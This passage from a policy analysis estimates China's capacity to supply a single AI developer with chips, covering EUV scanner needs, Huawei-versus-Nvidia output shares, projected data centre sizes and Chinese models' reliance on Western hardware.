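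China would also have to build many EUV scanners. A 5 nm-class process uses EUV on 12 to 14 layers. A scanner with the rated speed of ASML's NXE:3800E that worked half the time could support about 5,400 wafers a month, so making 100,000 wafers a month would take about 19 scanners. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 185. The Korea Herald puts ASML's production at about 70 EUV scanners a year.

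### Whether one developer can have enough

A state can distribute its chips less evenly than a market does, so the gap between two developers can be smaller than the gap in total output. If China gave half of Huawei's 2026 output to one developer, and an American developer bought a tenth of Nvidia's, the Chinese developer would get 440,000 H100-equivalents and the American one 2.3 million. The Chinese developer would have 19% as much as the American one, even though Huawei makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia.

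China can gain this factor of five only once, and it offsets only about two years of growth in Nvidia's output at 2.1-fold a year. If Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia made 100 million, the same division would give the Chinese developer 5% of its rival's supply.

Harithas argues that parity is unnecessary, so 19% or even 5% might be enough. Whether it is depends largely on how fast the requirement grows. If the largest data centre kept doubling in size every seven months from 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, it would reach about 15 million two years later. All the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 would fill only 7% of it. The largest single training run may need much less, about 2.5 million on Epoch AI's two-year projection, and China could come close to that by pooling several years of production. Harithas's argument is therefore stronger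 for the next year or two than for 2028, unless imports or the use of slower memory add a lot to supply.

Chinese developers have so far relied mainly on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. In January 2024, iFlytek released what was reportedly the first model trained entirely on Chinese chips. As of mid-2025, Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand Ascends each. Nobody has publicly shown that a cluster of 100,000 Ascends can train a leading model, partly because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's software.

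Beijing has not concentrated its chips as Harithas proposes. Dozens of Chinese companies have been developing language models and dividing the chip supply between them. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that computing power is its main constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. A secret project could have more chips than these companies do. Harithas suggests that China could hide a large cluster's electricity use at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, and that American officials might learn of a breakthrough one to two years late.

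China could also look for training methods that need less computing power, as Harithas expects it to do. Such methods would let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. But rivals with more chips could use the same methods to train more capable models, and Chinese developers have made that easier by publishing much of their work.
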